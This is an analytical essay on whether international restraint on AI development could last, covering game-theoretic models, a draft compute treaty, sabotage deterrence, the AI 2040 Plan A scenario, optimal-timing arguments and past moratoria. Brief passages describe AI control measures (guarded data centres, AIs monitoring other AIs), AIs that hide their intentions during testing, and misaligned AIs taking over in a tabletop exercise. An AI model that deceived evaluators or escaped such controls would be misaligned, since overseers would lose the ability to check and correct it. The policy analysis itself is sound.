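*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a game that continues over time, so it can show whether restraint would survive a lapse, which a model where each side chooses only once cannot. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. In the game, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. If the leading firm goes above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

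The firms' choices depend on how capability affects profit, how fast safety research advances, and the effective hazard. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's rises. Safety research advances at a fraction g of full development speed. The effective hazard is the constant risk of disaster that would make an endless race from the safe level worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual risk.

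| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Both racing and keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety, but not constant racing |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard of 0.9, where both patterns are stable. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.3448 if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing. A difference of only about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing. If the rival would respond by slowing down as well, the leader would do better to slow down.

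In the model, restraint can also recover from small breaches. If two equally advanced firms go slightly above the safe level, both stop until safety research catches up. But if they go too far above it, they keep racing, because they would give up too much growth by waiting and would be in danger the whole time. In the analogy of the ball on uneven ground, the height of the hollow's rim is the amount of unsafe capability the firms can build before they stop wanting to return to safety.

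In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes restraint more stable. It raises the level that firms can reach safely, so a firm that keeps to the limit gives up less growth, while exceeding the limit by a given amount remains just as dangerous. The earlier worry was that successful research would make a rush less dangerous and so remove the fear that holds a pause together. Which effect would be larger in practice depends on whether new safety methods would also work for a developer in a hurry.

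The model has no threshold beyond which one firm wins forever, so it doesn't address the main argument that restraint unravels. Firms in the model also see each other's progress immediately. A delay would make restraint harder to sustain, and when the hazard is moderate, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough.

### A treaty to supply the confidence

If restraint depends on each government's confidence that the others are holding back too, a treaty can strengthen restraint without changing what anyone wants. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is meant to work largely by assuring each government that the others have no secret projects. The United States and China would sit on a governing council and could add other powerful states to it.

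The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the total calculations used to train a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban is strict by the standards of 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that year, took about four times the permitted maximum. The draft also prohibits keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of the time, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

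Limits on computing power would soon become ineffective if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade inspection. It exempts safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing them and protecting whistleblowers.

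The halt could last for decades. Conditions for lifting it might include years of success in alignment research, agreement that the field's methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They prefer an agreement that could last a long time, since leaders could end it early.

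Governments would commit in stages, beginning with transparency and other measures to build confidence, and would take on more demanding duties as political support grew. Scher and colleagues note that arms control has usually developed this way. Small steps also suit a stag hunt, because each government can see how the other behaves before it risks much. But while governments move slowly, chips spread, governments may build secret facilities, and companies may train models so dangerous that inspectors would have to control the models' use as well as their training.

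Scher and colleagues give several reasons why the agreement could hold. They expect leaders who understood the danger to want it, since even a 10% chance of extinction should motivate them. AI chips are expensive and specialised, which makes large projects easier to find. The United States and China could also persuade or pressure almost every other country to join. Wide participation matters because a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries would probably gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

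They also give specific reasons for expecting failure. A country outside the agreement might build superintelligence, or a member might do so in secret. The agreement leaves existing chips in place, so a government that openly withdrew could move quickly. A new method that needed little computing power could make the limits useless, perhaps without warning. Leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk that a hidden project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. This is the choice in the stag hunt, and leaders would face it again whenever an intelligence agency reported something suspicious.

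The claim that a 10% risk should be enough is also weaker than it sounds. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a test by which a government that puts the risk at 10% would keep to a halt only if it considered extinction more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Many people would think so without hesitation, but the agreement can last only if the leaders of both major powers, and all their successors during the halt, think so too.

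### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that shared fear would be enough, because armed forces want many of the capabilities that a moratorium would prohibit and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They expect threats to restrain states instead. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

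Rivals would have a motive to sabotage a superintelligence project whether or not they believed that AI could escape control. The project would endanger everybody if it got out of control, and its owner could dominate everybody else if it didn't. Threats of sabotage could therefore restrain a government that thinks superintelligence is safe, which a shared fear of losing control cannot do.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of possible escalating attacks, from spying and covert interference in training, to open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, to missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They call MAIM the default because it needs no treaty, only a shared recognition that large data centres are easy to attack. Burying a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building it the ordinary way, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

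We can extend the stag hunt slightly to estimate what sabotage must achieve to deter a government from rushing. Suppose a government sees a 5% risk in rushing and none in going slowly, and values a shared order at 0.8. It values rushing at 0.95, so it would break an ordinary pause. If sabotage merely returned everyone to the shared order, the government would lose nothing by trying and would still rush. If being sabotaged also lowered its payoff by 0.1, perhaps through wrecked equipment and lost trade, sabotage would have to succeed at least 60% of the time to deter it. With a penalty of 0.5, a 23% success rate would be enough, but a penalty that large would probably mean something close to war.

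Better defences could therefore end the standoff by pushing the success rate below the required level. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors, and cyberattacks to get harder once developers defend themselves seriously. He doubts that even successful sabotage would reliably delay a project by months, and is unsure how much a few months would matter.

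Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They propose formal understandings that nobody will fortify AI data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences because a side that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. They also want governments to build the centres far from cities, make clear in advance how attacks would escalate, and allow inspections, so that rivals do not sabotage harmless projects. But a ban on fortified buildings wouldn't stop developers from improving their software security. Those improvements would weaken MAIM, yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want them, because developers need them to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models.

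Deterrence also depends on confidence that the rival is willing to attack. Mowshowitz argues that each side must believe that the other takes superintelligence seriously, will act to stop it and will either succeed or start a war. He cites North Korea, which correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that rivals must be able to detect and interrupt progress at some level before superintelligence appears. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, in AI Frontiers, warns that governments could miss a real breakthrough, or could misread normal activity and attack.

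Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also in AI Frontiers. They stress that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals, which gives those rivals a strong incentive to threaten sabotage. This is a good reason to expect threats but a weaker reason to expect them to work, because the state pursuing this advantage wants it for the same reason its rivals fear it.

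Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". States that want the benefits of better AI would have an incentive to accept inspection, because a rival that can see what a project is doing has less reason to sabotage it. MAIM would then lead to development under inspection, so its success depends on whether governments could make that change before sabotage stopped working.

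### Resilience instead of threats

Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, thinks MAIM would make war more likely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. It is also not obvious when to attack, so each government would watch the other with near paranoia. He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War did not become a direct war because each side could retaliate after an attack and so had little need to strike first, whereas MAIM depends on constant readiness to strike first.

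His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The two governments would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would gather better intelligence on AI progress and its dangers. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, the country would make its AI systems and its society harder to disrupt by dispersing and defending data centres, protecting critical infrastructure and preparing to recover from disasters.

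The plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. No single advance would then let one country dominate, and a government that fell behind in one area could respond before it was too late. Mazarr says most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing the competition as gradual, with the use and spread of AI mattering as much as the most powerful models. He accepts that a sudden, decisive threshold could change their minds. His case therefore depends on rejecting the main premise of those who think restraint unravels.

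Mazarr uses "restraint" to mean a promise not to attack, and AI development would still continue at a competitive pace. Writing for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar policy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* and state that it does not aim to restrict the pace of progress. Such plans might prevent a war over AI, but they would not give alignment researchers the extra time that a pause is supposed to provide.

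Resilience is also hard to combine with MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI facilities, while Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify theirs. If one country followed Mazarr's advice while its rival relied on the threat of sabotage, the rival could easily mistake the new defences for preparations to race.

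## The case that a few years of restraint are enough

Restraint on AI development doesn't have to last forever if people use the time to make further development safe. A pause that collapses after ten years was long enough if alignment researchers needed only eight. People who take this view can accept much of the argument that restraint breaks down, as long as this happens slowly.

Nobody knows how many years the researchers would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed the question in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He is sure three months would be too short, because developers will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some training runs with different designs. He thinks even ten years would probably be too short if humans did all the research. But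 he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, each as capable as a human expert and thinking a hundred times as fast, could finish in a few years.

The AIs doing this research would have to be honest, so developers must solve part of the alignment problem before the AIs can help with the rest. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* suggested that alignment could be further beyond us than a moon landing was beyond the ancient Greeks. If that is right, restraint would have to last for generations.

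Kokotajlo's team has run about a hundred tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with the United States and China having agreed in principle to a slowdown, and these went much better on average. In one that failed, the players capped computing power without checking what developers were using it for. They kept lowering the cap, so few people could work with advanced AI, and the AIs could not do alignment research themselves. After a couple of years a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. The games are poor evidence of how real governments would behave, because players act out what they already expect, but this one shows how a slowdown could last for years and still be wasted.

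### How long limits on computing power could hold

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could limit computing power enough to be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and large data centres are hard to hide. He expects the first years of a pause to be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries then.

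He is much less confident that restraint could last for decades. His main worry is algorithmic progress, which lets developers do more with the chips they already have. Many groups could also try to build dangerous AI, and a country could leave the coalition after a change of leadership. For the same reasons, he doubts that humanity could enforce a decision never to build superintelligence.

Carlsmith also prefers safety standards that developers would have to meet before each new level of capability. His model is the "responsible scaling policy", a company's promise to build more powerful systems only once specified safeguards are in place. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause during which researchers solve alignment and after which the race resumes as before.

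An arrangement of this kind has to survive a long series of decisions about whether to proceed, though it doesn't have to stop everyone for decades. Carlsmith would let the standards change with circumstances. For example, if secret projects were catching up, regulators might sensibly approve a step they would otherwise have delayed. He also suspects governments are less likely to adopt a restraint that offers no way forward, though he admits this isn't obvious, because a plain shutdown is simpler.

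### Why approval is hard between rivals

Green-lighting, or approving the next step once developers have met the agreed standards, is fairly straightforward within one country. A company gives the regulator a safety case, a detailed argument that its next system will be safe. The regulator decides whether the company may proceed and keeps its secrets from competitors. Carlsmith compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without building any.

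Between rival countries, the same review could expose secrets that each government considers vital to its security. Suppose the United States asks an international body to approve a new system. The reviewers need to know how the system works, and some of them come from China or might secretly work for it. American officials would assume that whatever the reviewers learn will reach Beijing. If China also had a hidden AI project, the secrets revealed in each approval could help that project advance faster and so shorten the time that restraint stays safe.

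Rivals could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods openly, but the leading country would give up its advantage and would regret doing so if cooperation broke down. They could approve nothing and stop, but that would remove the way forward that Carlsmith wants. Or one coalition could impose restraint on its adversaries and review only its own projects, which would concentrate a great deal of power in that coalition.

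Kokotajlo describes a technical way to check compliance. Chinese inspectors would bring a device containing Chinese AIs into an American data centre. The AIs would examine everything there and report only whether anyone had broken the rules, and the device would then be destroyed. American inspectors would do the same in China. Nobody has built such a system yet. Kokotajlo also assumes that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated all the leading American AI companies, in which case the United States would lose less by sharing its methods than officials might fear.

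### The ten years of *AI 2040*

In *AI 2040*, governments address the problem of secrets by making companies publish their research. The scenario's recommended course, Plan A, begins in 2029 with a deal between the United States and China. All new training stops for about six months while engineers convert existing data centres so that they can run AI models but not train large ones. Companies then train more capable systems in new, monitored data centres. The two governments cap capability and raise the cap together.

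In the mid-2030s they hold the cap at roughly the level of the best human experts. Kokotajlo calls this a sweet spot because developers could probably control such systems with fairly ordinary methods, and the systems could still double the size of the economy every year. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the methods. The AIs would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to humans. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the AIs would have to work out how to align one before it was built.

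Companies would publish what happens in their research clusters in real time, including how they design and train their models, but would keep conversations with customers private. A rival company or government could then spot a dangerous experiment almost at once, whereas monthly inspections would leave a month in which to cheat. Rivals would also have an incentive to point out flaws in a safety case, so regulators would hear both sides. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He insisted on full transparency, although he thinks it may be the least likely part of the plan to happen.

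After a few years of the deal, the world would have many more chips, which would shorten the time needed to reach superintelligence. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. The new data centres would therefore be made easy for the other side to destroy. Their chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. The United States might build its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, while China built its own in Canada. If the deal failed, destroying the new chips would return both sides to roughly where they had started, and strikes on these sites would be less likely to start a war than missile strikes near Washington or Beijing.

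The scenario gives a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A. If they do, Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette. That is much lower than the scenario's 48% chance that the deal will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Even if every catastrophe followed from such a failure, only about a third of the failures would end in catastrophe. The scenario's writers evidently expect that the world would usually survive the end of the deal.

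Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous system because they think it is safe. He considers this most likely in the early years, before regulators have much experience. His second worry is that the deal itself will break down, perhaps after a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI. Once the two sides stopped sharing information, each would suspect the other of racing and would probably start to race too.

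The writers do not expect the deal to last indefinitely. Alexander argues that an agreement that achieved nothing for fifty years would probably fall apart, and notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also gives a deadline based on the AI Futures Project's estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of all AI chips, and that a country secretly using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

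The scenario ends in about 2040, when governments are very sure that their AIs are aligned and hand over the deal's most important functions to them. The AIs get final control over such things as nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make ordinary policy. Alexander says the AIs could then delay superintelligence until 2100 if they needed to, because a human leader could no longer wreck the deal. Governments therefore have to keep the deal only until there are AIs that both sides trust to protect it.

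Plan A also allows the hold to continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. The hold would then depend on the kind of long-lived agreement that Plan A doubts is possible. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to a full halt mainly because of that same doubt.

### Disputes and exposed data centres

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until both agree to a ban. The author objects that countries sign agreements to avoid settling disputes by brute force, and would be reluctant to sign one in which failed bargaining could end with each destroying much of the other's economy. The author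 also suspects that no procedure would satisfy both countries, because neither would let other governments cast the deciding vote.

Kokotajlo, replying for the AI Futures Project, said the team had debated how much structure to impose. He invited the critic to suggest something better and argued that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. That may be true once the deal exists, but the critic's main point was that the lack of structure would make governments less willing to join.

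Friedman raises the related difficulty that Plan A offers China access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions most likely to make Washington refuse the deal. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as a way of holding China down. Inspections cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how much power each country should have.

The critical essay's author also fears that a government might destroy its rival's data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' chips. An unstable president might order an attack on impulse. Radar can show whether a country has launched nuclear missiles, but a warning of a dangerous AI project might rest on a disputed judgement by a panel of experts. Kokotajlo answers that a government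 would not destroy its rival's data centres over something like a tariff, because it would lose its own too.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the opposite warning, that governments might never carry out the threat. Plan A needs a country to be willing to destroy a violator's data centres, but the fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would deter this too. The country would also have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, that could mean destroying most of the physical economy on both sides.

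Hesitation would be dangerous because the violator could advance quickly. Forethought calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as when the deal began, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about five times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year at the start of the deal could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

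These two warnings probably apply at different times. Early in the deal, when little of the economy runs on the new data centres, a government could destroy them with little economic damage and might do so in an unrelated quarrel. Later, the damage would be ruinous, and a violator could expect its rival to hesitate. The threat would work best in between, when destroying the data centres would be too damaging for an ordinary dispute but still better than letting the other side build superintelligence alone.

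Kokotajlo accepts that a violator might call the other side's bluff. He imagines a new American president who believes a company's safety case and goes ahead, while other governments are worried but not enough to wreck their own economies. He thinks this would still be much better than an open race, because researchers would have had several more years to work and the whole world could have examined the safety case. This is a reasonable argument that the deal is better than no deal. But it also means the threat would not stop an advance that most people wrongly thought was safe, which is the failure he fears most.

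Forethought suggests starting the other way round, by banning new chips and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. If that deal failed, a country that wanted to race would first have to build the hardware, which takes time. Kokotajlo calls the idea very reasonable, though he still leans towards allowing more hardware, partly because governments can destroy a data centre but cannot undo the discovery of an algorithm. More computing power would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods.

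### What waiting costs people alive today

A delay does harm even if the restraint never fails. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which here is ordinary mortality. If a safe superintelligence could greatly extend human life, everyone who dies during the delay loses that chance. The paper considers only the interests of people who are alive now.

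In Bostrom's simplest model, people should launch superintelligence if doing so raises their life expectancy, which it could do even with a 97% chance of catastrophe. Someone with 40 years left to live would break even at that risk if survivors could expect to live about 1,330 years, since 3% of 1,330 is about 40. Bostrom has said this result does not make such a risk acceptable, because the model leaves out too much. His later models include progress in safety and allow for people valuing each additional year less than the one before.

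When safety can improve, the best time to launch depends mainly on how quickly the risk falls. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom's models generally support a slowdown of perhaps a few years at that point, but not of ten years or more, even if the risk starts as high as 99%. *AI 2040* also places its main hold just short of superintelligence, but that hold lasts longer.

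Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent. Carlsmith is more sympathetic to the method. He agrees that delay does harm, but disputes how much harm it does and whose interests should count.

Bostrom assumes a person alive today has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which corresponds to 40 more years of life on average. Carlsmith prefers 0.75%, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If a year of research cut the risk from AI by one percentage point, waiting would be worthwhile on Carlsmith's figure but not on Bostrom's. For a delay of a few years, Carlsmith's figure seems more appropriate, since most people now alive would not die until much later.

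Carlsmith also thinks that leaving out future generations is a serious moral omission. They would lose everything in a catastrophe but very little from a delay, unless some other disaster happens first. He puts the risk of such a disaster, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, at about 0.1% a year. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight present people receive. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

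The two philosophers are closer than these figures suggest. Bostrom told a critic that he was examining one part of a complicated question, and that he would not endorse, as his overall position, the view that only existing people matter. Carlsmith accepts that the background risk could rise during a slowdown, for example if AI made biological weapons easier to build. That would strengthen the case for ending the slowdown earlier, though it could also be a reason to start one earlier, before such AI exists.

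### When to stop waiting

Carlsmith makes this comparison for an ideal world in which restraint works perfectly. A simple rule, purely for illustration, can include the chance of collapse. People should wait another year as long as

fall in AI risk > background risk + (hazard × added risk from collapse)

Here AI risk is the chance of catastrophe if developers go ahead carefully, and the left side is how much a year of research would reduce that chance. The hazard is still the yearly chance of collapse, and the added risk is how much a collapse would raise the chance of catastrophe.

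Suppose the background risk is 0.1 percentage points a year, the chance of a collapse is 5% a year, and a collapse would add 10 points to the risk of catastrophe. Waiting a year then adds 0.1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.6 points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if research in that year cuts the AI risk by more than 0.6 points.

Research will probably achieve less each year as people use up the easiest ideas. Suppose the AI risk starts at 30% and each year of research removes 15% of what remains. The first year cuts the risk by 4.5 points, which would justify waiting even with a 40% chance of collapse that year. This is the best argument for seeking restraint that may not last. Later years reduce the risk by less, and the table shows when waiting stops being worthwhile.

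| Illustrative assumptions | Years worth waiting | AI risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard stays at 5%, collapse adds 10 points | 13 | 3.6% |
| Hazard rises by one percentage point a year | 8 | 8.2% |
| Hazard stays at 5%, but the added risk rises by 5 points a year | 6 | 11.3% |

The last row represents Forethought's worry that a collapse becomes more dangerous as chips accumulate. In both of the lower rows, people should go ahead at a much higher level of risk than in the first, because waiting longer would add more risk than it removes. If governments could reliably destroy the new chips, the risk added by waiting would rise less and people could wait longer.

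The rule is based only on the year ahead, so it can go wrong when research takes years to produce results. A five-year project might achieve nothing until its final year and then cut the AI risk by 5 points. Each of the first four years would fail the test, although the total loss from five years of waiting would be only about 3 points. Brain emulation could be such a project.

Governments would also have to agree on the numbers, which nobody can measure to a tenth of a percentage point. Under the same rule and the assumptions in the table's first row, a government that thinks the AI risk starts at 5% would want to stop waiting after two years, eleven years before one that thinks it starts at 30%.

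## The case that restraint may last too long

If a pause can end only when every party agrees, the government in the last example that put the AI risk at 30% could keep it going for eleven years after the other government wanted to end it. Demanding near-certainty would make the wait much longer. If research removes 15% of the remaining risk each year, bringing a 30% risk below 0.1% takes 36 years. With a 5% yearly chance of collapse, the pause would have only about a one-in-six chance of lasting that long.

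Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economic growth, argued in a 2023 essay that restraint could outlast its purpose. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10% to 50%. He counted a pause as indefinite if legal restrictions had no fixed end date and delayed advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with leaving developers alone. He defined advanced AI as systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of thinking.

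This definition covers much more than a permanent ban. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would count if it held for more than a decade, because its halt would end when the world met certain conditions rather than on a set date. *AI 2040*'s Plan A probably would not count, because it allows AI at the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s.

### Three ways to get stuck

Barnett describes three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments could ban advanced AI outright because of the kind of fear that led them to ban human cloning. They could announce a short pause and keep extending it. Or they could leave AI development legal but write rules so strict that nobody could meet them.

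He expects governments to keep extending a pause if companies have to prove that their systems are safe. A dangerous AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. Without a breakthrough in reading what goes on inside AI systems, he doubts that companies could meet such a standard within decades, or perhaps even centuries. Governments might also hesitate to lift the pause for fear of a sudden jump in capability, and the jump would grow the longer they waited. People with other reasons to oppose AI, such as fear for their jobs, could also defend the pause.

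Carlsmith agrees that the standard of proof is a problem, noting that some advocates of restraint want a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus before development resumes. He thinks requiring either would be a mistake even in an ideal world, because waiting has its own risks, and regulators don't need proof to weigh those risks against the benefit of another year's research.

One reader of Barnett's essay said he wanted permanent restrictions on any AI that developers could not rigorously show to be safe. He also wanted regulators to permit particular kinds of AI as researchers learned to make them safe, so the restrictions would narrow over time but never end.

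### How earlier moratoria ended

Barnett divides past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that turned into indefinite bans. He puts the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research in the first group, and the 1958 halt to nuclear tests and the bans on human cloning in the second. The test halt broke down in 1961, and a treaty banned most tests in 1963.

In 1974 a group of scientists asked their colleagues to hold off on two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material combined from different organisms. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind could have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other used DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The scientists wanted the halt to last only until an international conference had assessed the risks. That conference met at Asilomar in California in February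 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health issued those guidelines in July 1976, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

This moratorium ended quickly partly because the people who had called it wanted to do the research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes a Yale scientist who complained at an earlier meeting that safety precautions would reduce grants and delay the control of cancer. The scientists also didn't have to prove their experiments were safe. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains that the conference decided containment should match the estimated risk, so low-risk work could go ahead with light precautions. Regulators could release AI in similar steps while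 containment works, but that would not get them past the point where an AI could escape any containment they had.

Gain-of-function research gives viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how they might evolve. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a procedure for reviewing risky proposals one by one. But in May 2025, after the Covid-19 pandemic had made the research much more controversial, President Trump ordered a new suspension until officials wrote a stricter policy. So a moratorium can return years after it ends, and a review procedure can keep research going only while politicians trust the reviewers.

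Germany's nuclear moratorium is Barnett's example of a temporary measure that became permanent. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima disaster, the German government shut the country's oldest reactors for three months. That summer parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. But Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and the government had not postponed the closures until 2010. The moratorium lasted because a strong political movement had wanted to end nuclear power for years, so it is weak evidence that temporary measures become permanent by themselves.

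American nuclear power shows how strict rules can amount to a ban. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), a paper from the research group AI Impacts, notes that no American reactor begun after 1978 was completed until 2023. Building reactors stayed legal, but regulators kept adding requirements until new reactors were no longer profitable. In 1973 the government forecast that nuclear power would supply 56% of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s.

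Bans on human cloning have lasted partly because few people want to break them. The objection to cloning is largely moral, so making cloning safer would not remove it. When a reader suggested that AI might face a similar taboo, Barnett doubted it because rich companies are already trying to build advanced AI, the rewards would be larger and come sooner than with cloning, and anyone could cheaply copy a finished system. He also doubted that AI models disgust many people the way cloning does.

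Barnett's reasons suggest that an AI pause would face more pressure to end than a ban on cloning or a halt to nuclear power. Utilities can replace nuclear power with coal or gas, but a country without advanced AI has no obvious substitute. A serious accident could reduce the pressure to end a pause, as Fukushima did for nuclear power in Germany. Barnett chose these few cases to illustrate what might happen, so we can't use them to estimate how often moratoria last.

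### What many decades of restraint would need

Barnett also argues that a pause lasting many decades would probably require a world government. He compares a country that breaks the pause to a tax haven. Most governments would gain from a high minimum tax on capital, yet they have failed to stop small countries from undercutting it. A country that developed AI while others paused would gain far more than a tax haven does.

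Breaking the pause would also keep getting cheaper. Barnett estimates, based on the human brain's computing power, that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow training runs up to that size. If an international ban made computing eleven times as expensive, but prices otherwise kept halving every two to three years, they would return to their old level in about a decade. Governments would then have to watch more and more people, and police what people normally consider free speech to stop better algorithms. Barnett concludes, with some uncertainty, that only "a global police state" could plausibly sustain an indefinite pause for more than a few decades.

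He takes his picture of such a state from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed and moderately harmful ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In Bostrom's main example, anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and nothing could deter them, civilisation could not survive.

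The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

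Bostrom imagines a solution in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI systems watch the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. If the tags cost $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world economic output. He does not recommend this. He warns that surveillance or a world government could entrench a despotic regime, and he gives no overall verdict on either. He also leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

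How much surveillance a pause needs depends on how cheap it has become to build dangerous AI. As long as building it takes thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can watch factories and data centres instead of people. The loss of freedom from surveillance becomes relevant only if a small group could build dangerous AI with ordinary computers. AI Impacts expects this point to come later than current trends suggest, because a long pause would drive money and talent into other industries and algorithms would improve much more slowly.

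Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) combines the two objections, arguing that a global pause would probably never achieve its goals and that, if it could, enforcing it would create too great a risk of permanent tyranny. One of Barnett's readers replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett was less confident, since about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. But the two objections partly cancel out, because the more likely a pause is to collapse before its enforcement becomes tyrannical, the lower the risk of tyranny.

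### Institutions that do not age

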